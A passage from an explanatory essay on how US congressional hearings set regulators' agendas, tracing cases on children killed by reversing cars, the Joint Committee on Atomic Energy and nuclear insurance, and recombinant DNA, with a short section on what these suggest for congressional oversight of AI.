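# How legislative hearings on past technologies shaped what regulators came to worry about

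## What a legislative hearing is and how it reaches regulators

In a legislative hearing, a committee of lawmakers takes testimony on a specific bill. Witnesses give short statements, committee members question them, and the committee usually publishes a transcript. The US Congress has used hearings to learn about most of the major technologies of the past eighty years, including nuclear power, genetic engineering, computers, social media and, since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence. Witnesses have warned of explosions and epidemics, lost jobs, fraud, spying and injured children. Lawmakers wrote some of these harms into statutes and told a regulator to deal with them. They ordered studies of others and forgot some. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems get lawmakers' attention and others do not.

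### Who calls a hearing and who speaks

Each committee of Congress has a jurisdiction, the subjects on which it may write bills. Committees compete for jurisdiction, as they did over nuclear power. Within a committee, the chair has the most control. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan staff that does research for Congress, a House chair sets the agenda, calls the hearings, selects the witnesses and decides their speaking order.

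Nobody has a right to testify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), staff look for witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends an invitation. Some committees try to cover every reasonable point of view, while others invite only people who hold a particular one. House rules let minority-party members demand at least one day of witnesses of their own choosing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), they rarely do so, because the majority normally agrees beforehand to invite some of the witnesses they want. Even when they do, the chair picks the day, and the committee may refuse testimony that strays from the announced subject. The choice of witnesses can determine which hazard a committee hears about, as it did with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another.

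A hearing survives as a printed record, which has no legal force of its own. Matthew Glassman, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes the record as the edited transcript of the testimony together with members' questions. It also includes witnesses' longer written statements and often submissions from groups that did not testify. Committees generally print their transcripts, though the CRS's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes that they are not required to.

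Committees also hold nonlegislative hearings, which investigate a problem or oversee an agency without considering a bill. Official usage is looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) lists legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, and notes that these types overlap. It counts a hearing as legislative even before anyone has introduced a bill, if the committee is gathering information to shape one. Oversight hearings review how an agency runs its programs. Investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and their witnesses more often testify under subpoena and under oath.

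No hearing obliges Congress to legislate, and a committee that does write a bill may ignore everything it heard. *Studying Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, 2000) describes a database of 67,291 congressional hearings from 1946 to 1994 and 16,318 public laws from 1948 to 1994, or about four hearings for every law. Some of the laws were purely commemorative.

### One worry, from testimony to rule

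A small case shows how a hearing can lead to a regulation. On February 28, 2007, a Senate subcommittee met to discuss how cars kill and injure children outside ordinary traffic. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation printed the record as *Vehicle Safety for Children* (2008). Senators Hillary Clinton and John Sununu had introduced a bill the day before, and Sununu, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had asked for the hearing.

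Five witnesses spoke. Greg Gulbransen, a pediatrician from New York, described backing his SUV into his driveway one evening in 2002 and running over his two-year-old son Cameron, who was too small to see from the driver's seat. Packy Campbell, a former state legislator from New Hampshire, had lost a son when the boy's four-year-old brother climbed into a parked pickup and shifted it out of park. The others were an official of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, and the head of the carmakers' trade association. The bill covered reversing cars, power windows that trap children, and vehicles that roll away. NHTSA's witness said reversing cars killed at least 183 people a year and power windows killed one or two children a year.

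Both fathers complained that no government body had counted their sons' deaths. Campbell argued that NHTSA had to weigh costs against benefits before it could require a safety feature, and that it could not show much benefit without a count of deaths, so only an act of Congress could bypass that calculation.

A hazard may never be raised at a hearing if no group campaigns about it. Gulbransen told the senators that he would not have been there without Kids and Cars, a nonprofit that had spent years publicizing such deaths. Being raised at a hearing does not guarantee a law either, since Sununu had introduced an earlier version of the bill in 2005 and it never got through the Senate.

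Much then depends on the wording of the law. As introduced, the *Cameron Gulbransen Kids and Cars Safety Act of 2007* (2007) provided that the Secretary of Transportation "shall issue regulations" requiring power windows to reverse when they meet an obstruction. The bill that Congress passed, the *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* (2007), required the secretary only to "initiate a rulemaking to consider" such a rule. The department could therefore study reversing windows and decide against them. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that, under the House version, the department would then only have to explain its decision to Congress.

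To keep parked vehicles from rolling away, nineteen carmakers had already promised to fit all new vehicles by September 2010 with interlocks, which keep a car in park until the driver presses the brake. Campbell did not trust the promise, because the first published list of vehicles that met it had included a truck that did not, and because his nine-year-old had told him that people keep rules better than promises. The House bill made the interlocks a legal requirement.

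In the 2008 statute of the same name, signed a year to the day after the hearing, Congress ordered the department to begin a rulemaking on reversing cars within 12 months. The new rule would widen the area behind a vehicle that a driver must be able to see. Such an order is part of a regulator's statutory mandate, the duties and powers set by law that determine which harms it must act on.

A mandate can still be delayed inside the executive branch. The law called for a final rule by February 28, 2011, but let the department set a later date if it could not meet the deadline. NHTSA (2010) published a proposal in December 2010. According to Public Citizen's *Eliminating cars' blind spots to save lives*, the final draft then spent 19 months at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major regulations, and the department gave itself three extensions. Public Citizen was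 campaigning for the rule, so this is one side's account, though the dates are easy to check. In September 2013 safety groups asked a federal appeals court to order a rule within 90 days, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The final rule appeared in April 2014.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) requires that drivers be able to see a 10-by-20-foot zone behind the vehicle, which in practice means a camera, with full compliance by May 2018. The agency expected this to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road complies, in about 2054. It put the annual cost at $546 million to $620 million and the monetized benefits at $265 million to $396 million, counting only the 27 percent of new vehicles that it thought would otherwise lack cameras. These estimates roughly support the argument Campbell had made seven years earlier, and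 an agency free to choose might well have decided against the rule because of them.

Congress and the courts can each undo a rule after it is final. Major rules go back to Congress, which can overturn them. The GAO, Congress's audit office, sent its report *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) to the Senate committee whose subcommittee had heard the two fathers. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) describes a rule that a court struck down. After failures of Firestone tires killed more than a hundred people, an earlier law required NHTSA to mandate a warning system for underinflated tires. The agency's rule let carmakers comply with a sensor on a single tire. An appeals court threw out the rule as contrary to the law, and nearly three years after the statutory deadline there was still no valid rule.

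### Catastrophic risks and familiar economic harms

Arguments about which harms lawmakers take seriously often divide harms into two kinds. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over AI. A familiar economic harm is a loss lawmakers already know, such as high prices, lost jobs, fraud or monopoly. The division is useful because the two kinds put different demands on a committee. People who warn of a catastrophe usually have no victims to bring to a hearing and no past cases to count, while those who warn of fraud can point to existing laws against it and to agencies and committees that deal with it every year.

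The two categories are also incomplete. The deaths in driveways fit neither, because they happened one at a time and the fathers had not come to talk about money. Harm to children in general, loss of privacy, and the fear of falling behind a rival country also fit neither. A financial crash fits both, since it consists of the ordinary losses that banking committees handle all the time and can wreck a whole economy. So if lawmakers pass over a catastrophic risk, they have not necessarily turned to an economic harm instead.

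### Do hearings only follow the news?

A skeptic might say that the hearing process matters little because committees follow headlines and the public mood, so we could learn as much from front pages as from the hearing record.

*The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006, counting both by month across 16 domestic topics. When a topic's share of the front page rose by one percentage point, its share of hearings over the following months rose by about 0.44 points on average.

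Sudden bursts of coverage had a disproportionate effect on hearings. The study used an existing definition of a "media storm", in which coverage of a topic jumps by at least 150 percent in a week, takes up at least a fifth of the front page, and lasts a week or more. Outside storms, an extra point of coverage brought about 0.26 points of hearings. The effect was about 50 percent larger with one recent storm on the topic, and twice as large with two. Once the model accounted for the amount of coverage, storms increased the effect of each additional story but did not add hearings by themselves. When the researchers estimated storm and non-storm months separately, the difference only approached statistical significance.

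The same results also count somewhat against the skeptic's view. Public concern, which Gallup measured by asking people to name the country's most important problem, had no significant effect on hearings. Hearings also influenced news, though less strongly than news influenced hearings. The full model, which includes past hearings, explained only about five percent of the month-to-month variation within topics. Monthly counts of hearings are noisy, so that figure deserves limited weight, but it is far from what we would expect if committees simply followed the paper. Walgrave and colleagues do not claim that the press acts as an independent cause, since reporters and committees may both be reacting to the same event, such as a hurricane.

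Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, see the press mostly as an amplifier. In their example, the crime wave of the 1980s, rising crime drew news coverage, which drew policymaking, which drew more coverage, and the cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. They also cite Wolfe's finding that news coverage affected how fast a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it passed.

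These studies measure attention to topics, giving each story and each hearing a single code, such as transportation or health. A wave of stories about bad tires may well lead to more hearings on transportation, but the counts don't show whether those hearings focused on the tires, the inattentive regulator or the price of a recall. Those are differences in framing, which means describing an issue so that one harm, cause or remedy stands out.

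### Do hearings change what agencies do?

A hearing that takes up a harm might still be only for show. Feinstein, a legal scholar, ran the largest test of this, on 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012. He counted as an infraction any criticism of an agency in an inspector general's report, in a list of top management challenges from Congress's auditors, or in an editorial in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. He recorded whether a committee held a hearing on the matter within 12 months, and whether the same agency drew the same kind of criticism in the 12 months after that.

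Simply comparing problems that got hearings with problems that didn't would mislead, because some problems are harder to solve than others and committees do not pick them at random. The tire law is again an example. In early 2002 an inspector general faulted NHTSA on several counts. Legislators at a House hearing attacked the agency for missing its deadline on a database of defect reports, and the first phase was ready within the year. They also complained about the late tire-pressure rule, with the poor result described above. The agency fixed another problem, a lack of peer review among its analysts, without prompting from legislators, probably because it was easy.

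Feinstein therefore paired each infraction that drew a hearing with a similar one that did not. Both infractions in a pair came from the same two-year Congress and the same one of 42 subject areas, and he matched them as closely as he could on nine other factors, including press attention and the political distance between agency, committee and Congress. Infractions recurred 40.9 percent of the time without a hearing and 33.3 percent of the time with one. The difference is 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5 percent in relative terms, and people usually quote the relative figure.

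I would take that as decent evidence that oversight hearings do something.

Matching can only balance what Feinstein could measure, though, and he says he could not measure how much donors or interest groups cared about an issue. For the most politically sensitive infractions, the estimated effect was 14.6 percent, and the true effect could be zero. The study also measures criticism of agencies rather than their conduct, so an agency that had merely stopped attracting complaints would look reformed. The design does not show why hearings work. Feinstein suspects that agencies fear new legislation, but he allows that embarrassment might be enough. The estimate could also be too low, because an agency may reform to avoid a hearing that then never takes place.

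The study's larger limit is that it covers only oversight of existing programs, since an infraction is a failing in something an agency already does. It cannot show whether a new harm raised in testimony ends up in a statute, or which of several harms does.

That requires reading case by case and asking each time which harms witnesses testified to, which lawmakers wrote into law, and which they left out. The last question is the hardest to answer from a printed record. Power windows are easy to trace because both the strong and the weak wording survive. But a harm that no invited witness raised won't appear in the transcript, and finding it means looking at what people outside the hearing room were saying at the time.

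## How the committee in charge decides which harm is examined: nuclear power

A harm gets into the hearing record only if a committee with jurisdiction over the subject wants to hear about it. Usually several committees have jurisdiction, so a witness whom one chair ignores may be heard by another. Nuclear power was an exception from 1946 to 1977. During those years the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members wanted the technology to succeed, handled nearly every bill on atomic weapons and atomic power for both chambers of Congress.

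### One committee for the whole subject

The committee came out of a fight over jurisdiction. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, allies of President Truman introduced a War Department bill that would have left atomic energy largely in military hands. The House sent it to its Military Affairs Committee, which approved it within weeks. Congressional Research Service analyst Christopher Davis (2004) writes in *9/11 Commission Recommendations* that several senators feared sending the bill to the matching Senate committee would suggest that "atomic energy is to be used only as a war instrument". The Senate instead set up a special committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, a first-term senator.

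McMahon's hearings produced a different bill, which put atomic energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created the Joint Committee to oversee it. Truman had meanwhile privately withdrawn his support for the War Department's bill, so the choice of committee was not the only reason it failed. No civilian nuclear power plant existed yet, and members argued on the floor mostly about patents, private enterprise and atomic secrets.

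The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 sent the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" relating primarily to atomic energy, and it required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had nine senators, nine representatives and about 20 staff, at a time when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks. It also had secret data that no other committee could see. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the country had, and where they were, only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

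These powers made the committee hard to contradict. It could send the same bill to the House and the Senate, and if the two chambers passed different versions, its own members met to settle the difference. Few other members of Congress knew much about nuclear power, and most deferred to the committee. Davis notes that Congress had fewer alternatives to choose from because both chambers started with the same proposal.

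The Joint Committee's members also believed in nuclear power, and they pressed a cautious AEC to expand its programs. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, whose 1961 study Davis draws on, thought the committee's essence was a "positive sense of mission". The AEC had to promote atomic energy and also protect the public from it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1997), a history of early nuclear regulation, traces the agency's long effort to keep people safe without rules that would slow the industry's growth. A more skeptical overseer might have pushed the AEC toward stricter rules.

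### What the committee heard

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed its unclassified publications since 1945, with the dates of each hearing. The early entries concern appointments, labor relations, espionage, civil defense, and the government-owned towns around atomic plants. In March 1950 the committee held two days of hearings on the lease of a department store in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Green and Rosenthal described weapons as the committee's main concern, and much of that work took place in closed sessions.

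In 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act shifted the emphasis toward civilian power, and from 1955 the committee reviewed the industry's progress every year. These reviews took up 49 days of hearings between 1955 and 1960. Time's *Atomic Energy* describes one from the mid-1950s, where the harm under discussion was too little nuclear power. The AEC's chairman and a fellow commissioner gave opposite answers on whether the United States was falling behind other nations in commercial atomic power.

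Over the same six years, the committee held 12 days of hearings on fallout from weapons tests, six days on industrial radioactive waste, and seven days of hearings with "reactor safety" in the title. That phrase first appears in a title in 1957, and "waste" first appears in 1959.

Hearing titles are a crude guide to what was discussed. Witnesses at the annual reviews may well have talked about safety, and the list leaves out whatever members heard in secret. The 12 days on fallout also show that the committee was willing to hear about radiation, but fallout came from bombs, so members could examine it at length without casting doubt on power plants. In *The Politics of Attention*, the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner (2005) give a general explanation for this sort of selection. A small group that controls a subject works from an incomplete picture of it and filters out information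 that seems irrelevant to that picture. Their examples are the environmental effects of pesticides, when officials cared about farm output, and civilian nuclear power, where the guiding idea was scientific progress.

### The accident study and the insurance law

In 1957 the government published a forecast of a nuclear catastrophe, and six months later Congress passed a law about who would pay for one. The question of insurance had come up before the forecast, which suggests that the law was not a misplaced response to its warning.

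Private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bring damage claims larger than any insurer would cover. In May and June 1956, the Joint Committee held six days of hearings on indemnity, a government promise to pay such claims. It then asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the request was part of the work on the pending indemnity bill.

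Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the estimate, which became known by its report number, WASH-740. WASH-740 considered an accident at a large reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. The reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling fails, and so does the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. The worst-case estimate was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The anti-nuclear network WISE also gives a figure of up to 150,000 square miles of contaminated land.

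The study had no comparable figure for how likely the accident was. The AEC polled experts and maintained that it was very improbable, but the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* notes the lack of a proper calculation. An insurer needs the yearly probability of a loss to set a fair premium, which is roughly that probability multiplied by the loss. If the yearly chance of a $7 billion accident at a given reactor were one in a million, the premium would be about $7,000, and if it were one in ten thousand, the premium would be $700,000. Nobody could show which was closer, and no private insurer could have paid out $7 billion in any case.

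The committee wanted reactors built, so it saw Brookhaven's accident forecast as an argument for government insurance. In late March 1957 it held three days of hearings titled "Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety". The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2. It committed the government to cover damages beyond what private insurers would pay, and it capped total liability for any one accident at $560 million, about a twelfth of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

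The act helped people living near a plant as well as the industry, because it gave them a source of compensation that a bankrupt utility could not have provided. It also gave a legal basis to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts. In the Joint Committee's summary of the law, this is the only provision that bears on preventing an accident. Congress left the AEC, which was also in charge of promoting the industry, to decide where companies could build reactors and how strong the containment had to be.

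WISE judges the episode more harshly, saying the AEC responded to a catastrophic risk by using the study to lobby for the bill and rush it through. The American Nuclear Society says the committee ordered the study for the bill, which would make it harder to blame the agency alone. Both agree that the forecast helped the bill. Committee members heard testimony about a catastrophic risk, but the part of it they wrote into law was a familiar economic harm, the money that companies and their insurers stood to lose.

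The committee continued to link reactor safety with insurance, hearing the two subjects together in 1959, 1960 and April 1962. It printed the 1962 record as *Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1962). Waste received less attention in legislation. The committee's 1959 hearings on waste fill five volumes, but none of the atomic energy laws it listed from 1959 through 1973 mentions waste in its title or summary. The yearly spending bills may have funded some work on it.

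The committee had ordered the 1957 forecast to help the nuclear industry, but the industry's opponents made more use of it. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. Nearly two decades after 1957, Time judged that the original figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument, including those of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

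### How the committee lost the subject

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the outline of a book on how powerful interests lose, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) use nuclear power as their main example of how a "policy monopoly" is built and collapses. They followed eight issues across the twentieth century, using indexes of magazine articles, newspaper stories and congressional hearings. They write that Americans believed in 1955 that atomic power would be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later thought it dangerous and somehow devious.

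The theory has two parts. One is the policy image, the mix of facts and feelings that people attach to a subject. The other is the venue, the institution with authority over it. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, explain how the two affect each other. While people associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical skill, outsiders had little reason to interfere, and the specialists kept control. When opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage, other politicians began to feel entitled to a say. These newcomers usually wanted change, because members who are content with a policy have little reason to take it away from the people running it. So the tone of hearings can change quickly when new committees enter, even if nobody on the old committee has changed their mind.

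Some members of the Joint Committee did change their minds. Davis describes concern about safety and public health growing at the start of the 1970s, first in Congress at large and then inside the committee, whose members disagreed about whether it should become a panel on energy in general. The committee's control over the AEC was also weakening. In 1973 the agency's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized its staff without the consent the committee had always insisted on.

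The AEC was abolished before the committee. Critics had long complained that the agency could not honestly regulate an industry it was also promoting. In the fall of 1974 President Ford signed a law that divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would license and inspect power plants, and the Energy Research and Development Administration. The NRC's statutory mandate did not include promoting the industry.

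In October 1974 the House also changed its rules to require the Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, which had no part in the Joint Committee's work, to continuously review nonmilitary nuclear energy, including nuclear waste disposal. This gave the Interior Committee a reason to pay attention to waste, 15 years after the Joint Committee's five volumes.

By then the Joint Committee was also hearing from critics. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, Nader previewed a February 1976 hearing at which the committee's chairman, John Pastore, would hear from four engineers he had invited. Nader called Pastore the Senate's leading booster of atomic power. Three of the engineers had just quit General Electric and one had just left the NRC, all over unresolved dangers. Late that year the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the industry. House Democrats stripped the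 committee of its power in January 1977, and the two chambers abolished it that August.

### How a committee enters a rival's territory

The House gave the Interior Committee only a right to review and study, but that right could matter a good deal. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) explains that strict rules decide which committee may consider a bill, so a chair without jurisdiction over nuclear power cannot hold a legislative hearing on a nuclear bill. Nonlegislative hearings are much less restricted, so a chair whose committee deals with rivers, for example, may investigate what reactors do to the water.

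An ambitious chair can use such a hearing to recast a question about energy as one about rivers, which the chair's committee does control, and so strengthen the committee's claim to the next bill. The hearing can also embarrass the committee that has jurisdiction into acting on an issue it would rather leave alone.

Talbert and his coauthors tested the idea on all committee hearings from 1945 to 1986 about nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and drug abuse, and they interviewed committee staff. They found that jurisdiction shifted considerably over time for both legislative and nonlegislative hearings. Nonlegislative hearings were particularly important when chairs set out to redefine an issue or encroach on another committee's territory.

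The choice of issues limits the finding. In nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, a protected industry came under attack during these decades, so the sample favors cases in which outsiders gained influence. A subject that one committee controlled for forty years with little outside attention would make a useful comparison. The finding is still a reason to take hearings that lead to no bill more seriously, because they can bring a neglected harm to a committee willing to write it into law.

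### Did the new committees cause the change?

The new committees may simply have followed public opinion. Cohen and Lichter (1983) write that the public soured on nuclear power first, and that stricter oversight and more congressional and regulatory hearings followed. If they are right, it made little difference which committee held the hearings, and the Joint Committee would have had to change course even if Congress had kept it.

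Much of the chronology supports the view that a change in opinion led to the change of venue. Opponents were winning outside Congress while the Joint Committee still controlled the subject. *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (Cohen 1979), a dissertation by a different Cohen, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation in licensing cases had a major effect on licensing and on the cost of plants. A newspaper report that Davis quotes attributes the committee's loss of power to House liberals' determination to slow nuclear energy down. Three Mile Island can't explain the committee's fall, because the accident happened in 1979, two years after Congress had abolished the committee.

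Baumgartner and Jones's argument does not depend on committees being the first cause. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they argue that institutions are effects of policy fights as well as causes of them. They and their colleagues also examined federal crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and hearings all rose together, and concluded that nobody could say which was the primary cause. The same is probably true of nuclear power, though opinion outside Congress seems to have changed before the committees did.

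New committees and agencies probably did more than public attention to make the change last, because their mandates and jurisdictions remain after attention moves on. The choice of committee also affects how lawmakers respond to the same facts. In 1957, a committee that wanted reactors received a forecast of 3,400 deaths, and the result was insurance. A committee responsible for public health would probably have started with a different remedy, but this is a guess, because no such committee had jurisdiction over nuclear power then.

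### What this suggests for AI

Many committees in Congress claim a part of artificial intelligence, and none controls it as the Joint Committee controlled nuclear power. If the nuclear case is a guide, no single group of enthusiasts should be able to keep a harm out of the hearing record, because an AI researcher turned away by one chair can try several others. Secrecy should also shield AI less from scrutiny. The Joint Committee owed much of its power to data that other members of Congress could not see. AI companies hold information that Congress lacks, but they don't share it with one favored committee.

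Chairs gain most from a subject when they can describe it as something their committee already handles. We should expect a commerce committee to hear about fraud and unsafe products, a judiciary committee about copyright and crime, and an armed services committee about rival powers. These committees can already write bills about those harms. No committee is clearly responsible for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, so it may come up in many hearings without becoming any committee's main business. That would change if a chair saw it as a way to claim AI for their committee, as chairs did with other harms in the cases that Talbert and colleagues studied.

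Divided jurisdiction should also produce more hearings than laws, because committees with overlapping claims have to bargain before a bill can advance, and any of them can delay it. The Joint Committee could put one text before both chambers, and between 1958 and 1977 only four of its yearly AEC spending bills needed a conference to reconcile two versions. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) trace part of the gridlock in today's Congress to how well the committee system processes information about problems and solutions. Poor processing would make the bargaining even harder.

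Congress could create a single committee for AI. In 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested a similar approach to overseeing intelligence, with the Joint Committee as a possible model. Such a committee could probably get more AI laws passed, but the harms it took seriously would depend on its mission, and the members most eager to join might be those who most want the technology to succeed.

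AI may also be a clearer test than nuclear power was of whether the choice of committee matters. Several committees are hearing about the same systems in the same years, with the same public opinion in the background. If they come to worry about much the same harms, the choice of committee matters less than Baumgartner and Jones believe.

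## How the choice of witnesses defines the hazard: recombinant DNA

At least four subcommittees, two in each chamber, held hearings on recombinant DNA between 1975 and 1977, and no committee controlled the subject as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had controlled nuclear power. Even so, the bills of those years dealt mainly with one hazard, the escape of a dangerous organism from a laboratory. Biologists had described the danger that way before Congress took an interest, and Congress turned to biologists to explain it.

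Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and join it to other DNA, often a small ring called a plasmid. They then put the joined molecule into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes.

### How the scientists defined the problem

In July 1973, biologists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire learned that colleagues could now link DNA from different sources. The next morning Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute and the meeting's co-chair, told them that "such experiments raise moral and ethical issues because of the potential hazards". She later repeated her remarks in a talk that appears in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She described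 the ethical question as how to protect laboratory workers and the public from a possibly dangerous molecule. She did not ask who would own the technique or whether anyone should use it on people.

At the biologists' request, the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In 1974 the committee called for a pause in some experiments and an international conference. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to draft rules.

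The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg's committee worked through the last night on a plan, which the others readily accepted. They kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and asked NIH to match the safety precautions for the rest to their risk. One precaution was biological containment, which meant using only mutant strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that would die almost at once outside a test tube.

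Asilomar brought alarmed headlines, and two months later Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate health subcommittee, held a hearing. The catalogue entry for the Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee's *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975) gives its subject as the "relationship of free society and its scientific community". That is broader than laboratory safety and includes the question of who should decide. One critic told Time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Another, Jonathan King of MIT, objected that NIH had put David Hogness, who was inserting unidentified pieces of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, in charge of drafting the rules. King compared the choice to asking the chairman of General Motors to write the specifications for safety belts.

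### What the NIH guidelines covered

NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, and published them in the Federal Register on July 7. In *Summary Statement*, NIH director Fredrickson (1977) told Kennedy's subcommittee that before issuing them he had taken comments from specialists in law, ethics and consumer affairs as well as from scientists. The guidelines banned some experiments and any release of recombinant molecules into the environment. Other experiments required one of four levels of physical containment, and often a weakened microbe as well. Each institution set up a biohazards committee.

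A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its federal grant. Singer thought this a powerful sanction and reported that some scientists had destroyed material they had made legitimately under the Asilomar rules but could not keep under the stricter guidelines. A company with no federal grant faced no such penalty. At a House hearing in March 1977, Tim Lee Carter, a physician and Republican congressman from Kentucky, asked what would happen if an independent laboratory wanted to do this research. "At the present time, there are no rules, that cover private," Fredrickson replied, according to the transcript of the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977). The drug companies' trade association had adopted the guidelines as its own standard, but no regulator could enforce them against its members.

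The Environmental Defense Fund (1976), together with the Natural Resources Defense Council, had already petitioned the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to regulate the research itself. One possible basis was a law against the spread of communicable disease. Lawyers from the federal regulatory agencies reviewed that law and three others, on workplace safety, toxic substances and hazardous cargo. They concluded that no combination of the four would clearly cover every laboratory, and that a broad reading of them would probably be challenged in court.

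The guidelines addressed only one harm, and they left Congress a clear gap to fill because they did not cover work without federal funding. Singer herself told the House that there was an "urgent need" to extend them to such work.

### The other harms that came up

Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, took testimony on three bills over three days in March 1977. On the last day the members' questions went well beyond laboratory safety. Rogers asked about a Defense Department suggestion that some work might need a national security exemption. He and Henry Waxman of California asked about the Central Intelligence Agency, and Fredrickson said that the agency had not helped draw up the federal policy and that he did not know whether it did such research. These exchanges came close to the subject of biological weapons, but the members framed them as questions about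 which agencies would follow the guidelines.

Carter, who was interested in human heredity, asked whether scientists could clone a frog. Fredrickson thought not, and Carter correctly told him that they had. Carter then asked about cloning people within 15 or 25 years, and about the engineered castes of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Fredrickson thought human cloning highly unlikely in that time and said that confusing recombinant DNA with "so-called genetic engineering" was "a dangerous distortion". Carter pointed out that Fredrickson had called the idea dangerous without saying whether it was possible. The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by physicists worried about the atomic bomb, had also raised the subject, warning its members of the "risky potential of improving man himself" in a newsletter, FAS (1976).

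Radical scientists worried about commercial control. In Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, members of King's organization described molecular biologists briefing Wall Street and a Commerce Department proposal to speed up patents on the technique. Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents and in June 1976 had asked NIH to review its policy on who owned inventions made with its grants. Fredrickson told Rogers's subcommittee that a federal committee was still studying the matter.

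The fullest hearings began on March 29, 1977, before Ray Thornton of Arkansas and his subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology. They lasted twelve days, and the printed record is 1,293 pages long. Thornton held the nonlegislative hearings to consider science policy. He asked Singer to speak first because of what she had said at the Gordon Conference.

Singer defined the subject for the subcommittee, saying that scientists had posed recombinant DNA as "a problem in the safety of living things". She acknowledged that some people found this too narrow and wanted to consider what others might later do with the knowledge. She agreed that society should consider it, but in a broader setting than a discussion of laboratory practice, and only once the knowledge existed. She thought it was a sham to demand this beforehand. Harold Hollenbeck, the subcommittee's senior Republican,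 had opened with a similar focus, wanting to learn whether the public's fear of harm was well founded or exaggerated and, if well founded, how to contain the danger.

The witness list for the first five days has 18 principal speakers, all with the title of doctor. Fifteen worked for universities, hospitals, research institutes or government research agencies. The other three spoke for Cetus, an early biotechnology company, for the drugmaker Eli Lilly and for the drug industry's trade association. Well-known critics such as the Harvard biologist George Wald were on the list, but they too were scientists. No labor union, church or neighborhood group spoke on those days.

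Thornton did hold a session on ethics, on the eleventh of the twelve days. Marc Lappé, who had moved from laboratory science to bioethics and then to California's health department, complained to the House Committee on Science and Technology that the National Academy of Sciences opposed further public involvement in regulating the research. The academy was acting, he said, as if "the continued separation of science and the people" were desirable. He believed basic science flourished only without regulation, but he wanted people it might harm to have some recourse through their representatives. In a paper in the same hearing record, critics went further, writing, "Those at risk must be involved in making the choice."

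Committees did hear about ownership, heredity, secrecy and public control, but only late, or when a member raised them with a witness who had come to discuss something else. They heard about laboratory escape first, and it already had a definition, a set of experts and a remedy.

### Why Congress passed no law

By the summer of 1977 both chambers had bills to extend the guidelines to everyone. Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the legislation for Rogers's subcommittee, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo from early 1978, that the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the guidelines were sound and should apply to all laboratories. Nobody, he wrote, had ever proposed any other safety standard. He therefore did not attribute the bills' failure to a dispute about how dangerous the research was, which would be the usual explanation.

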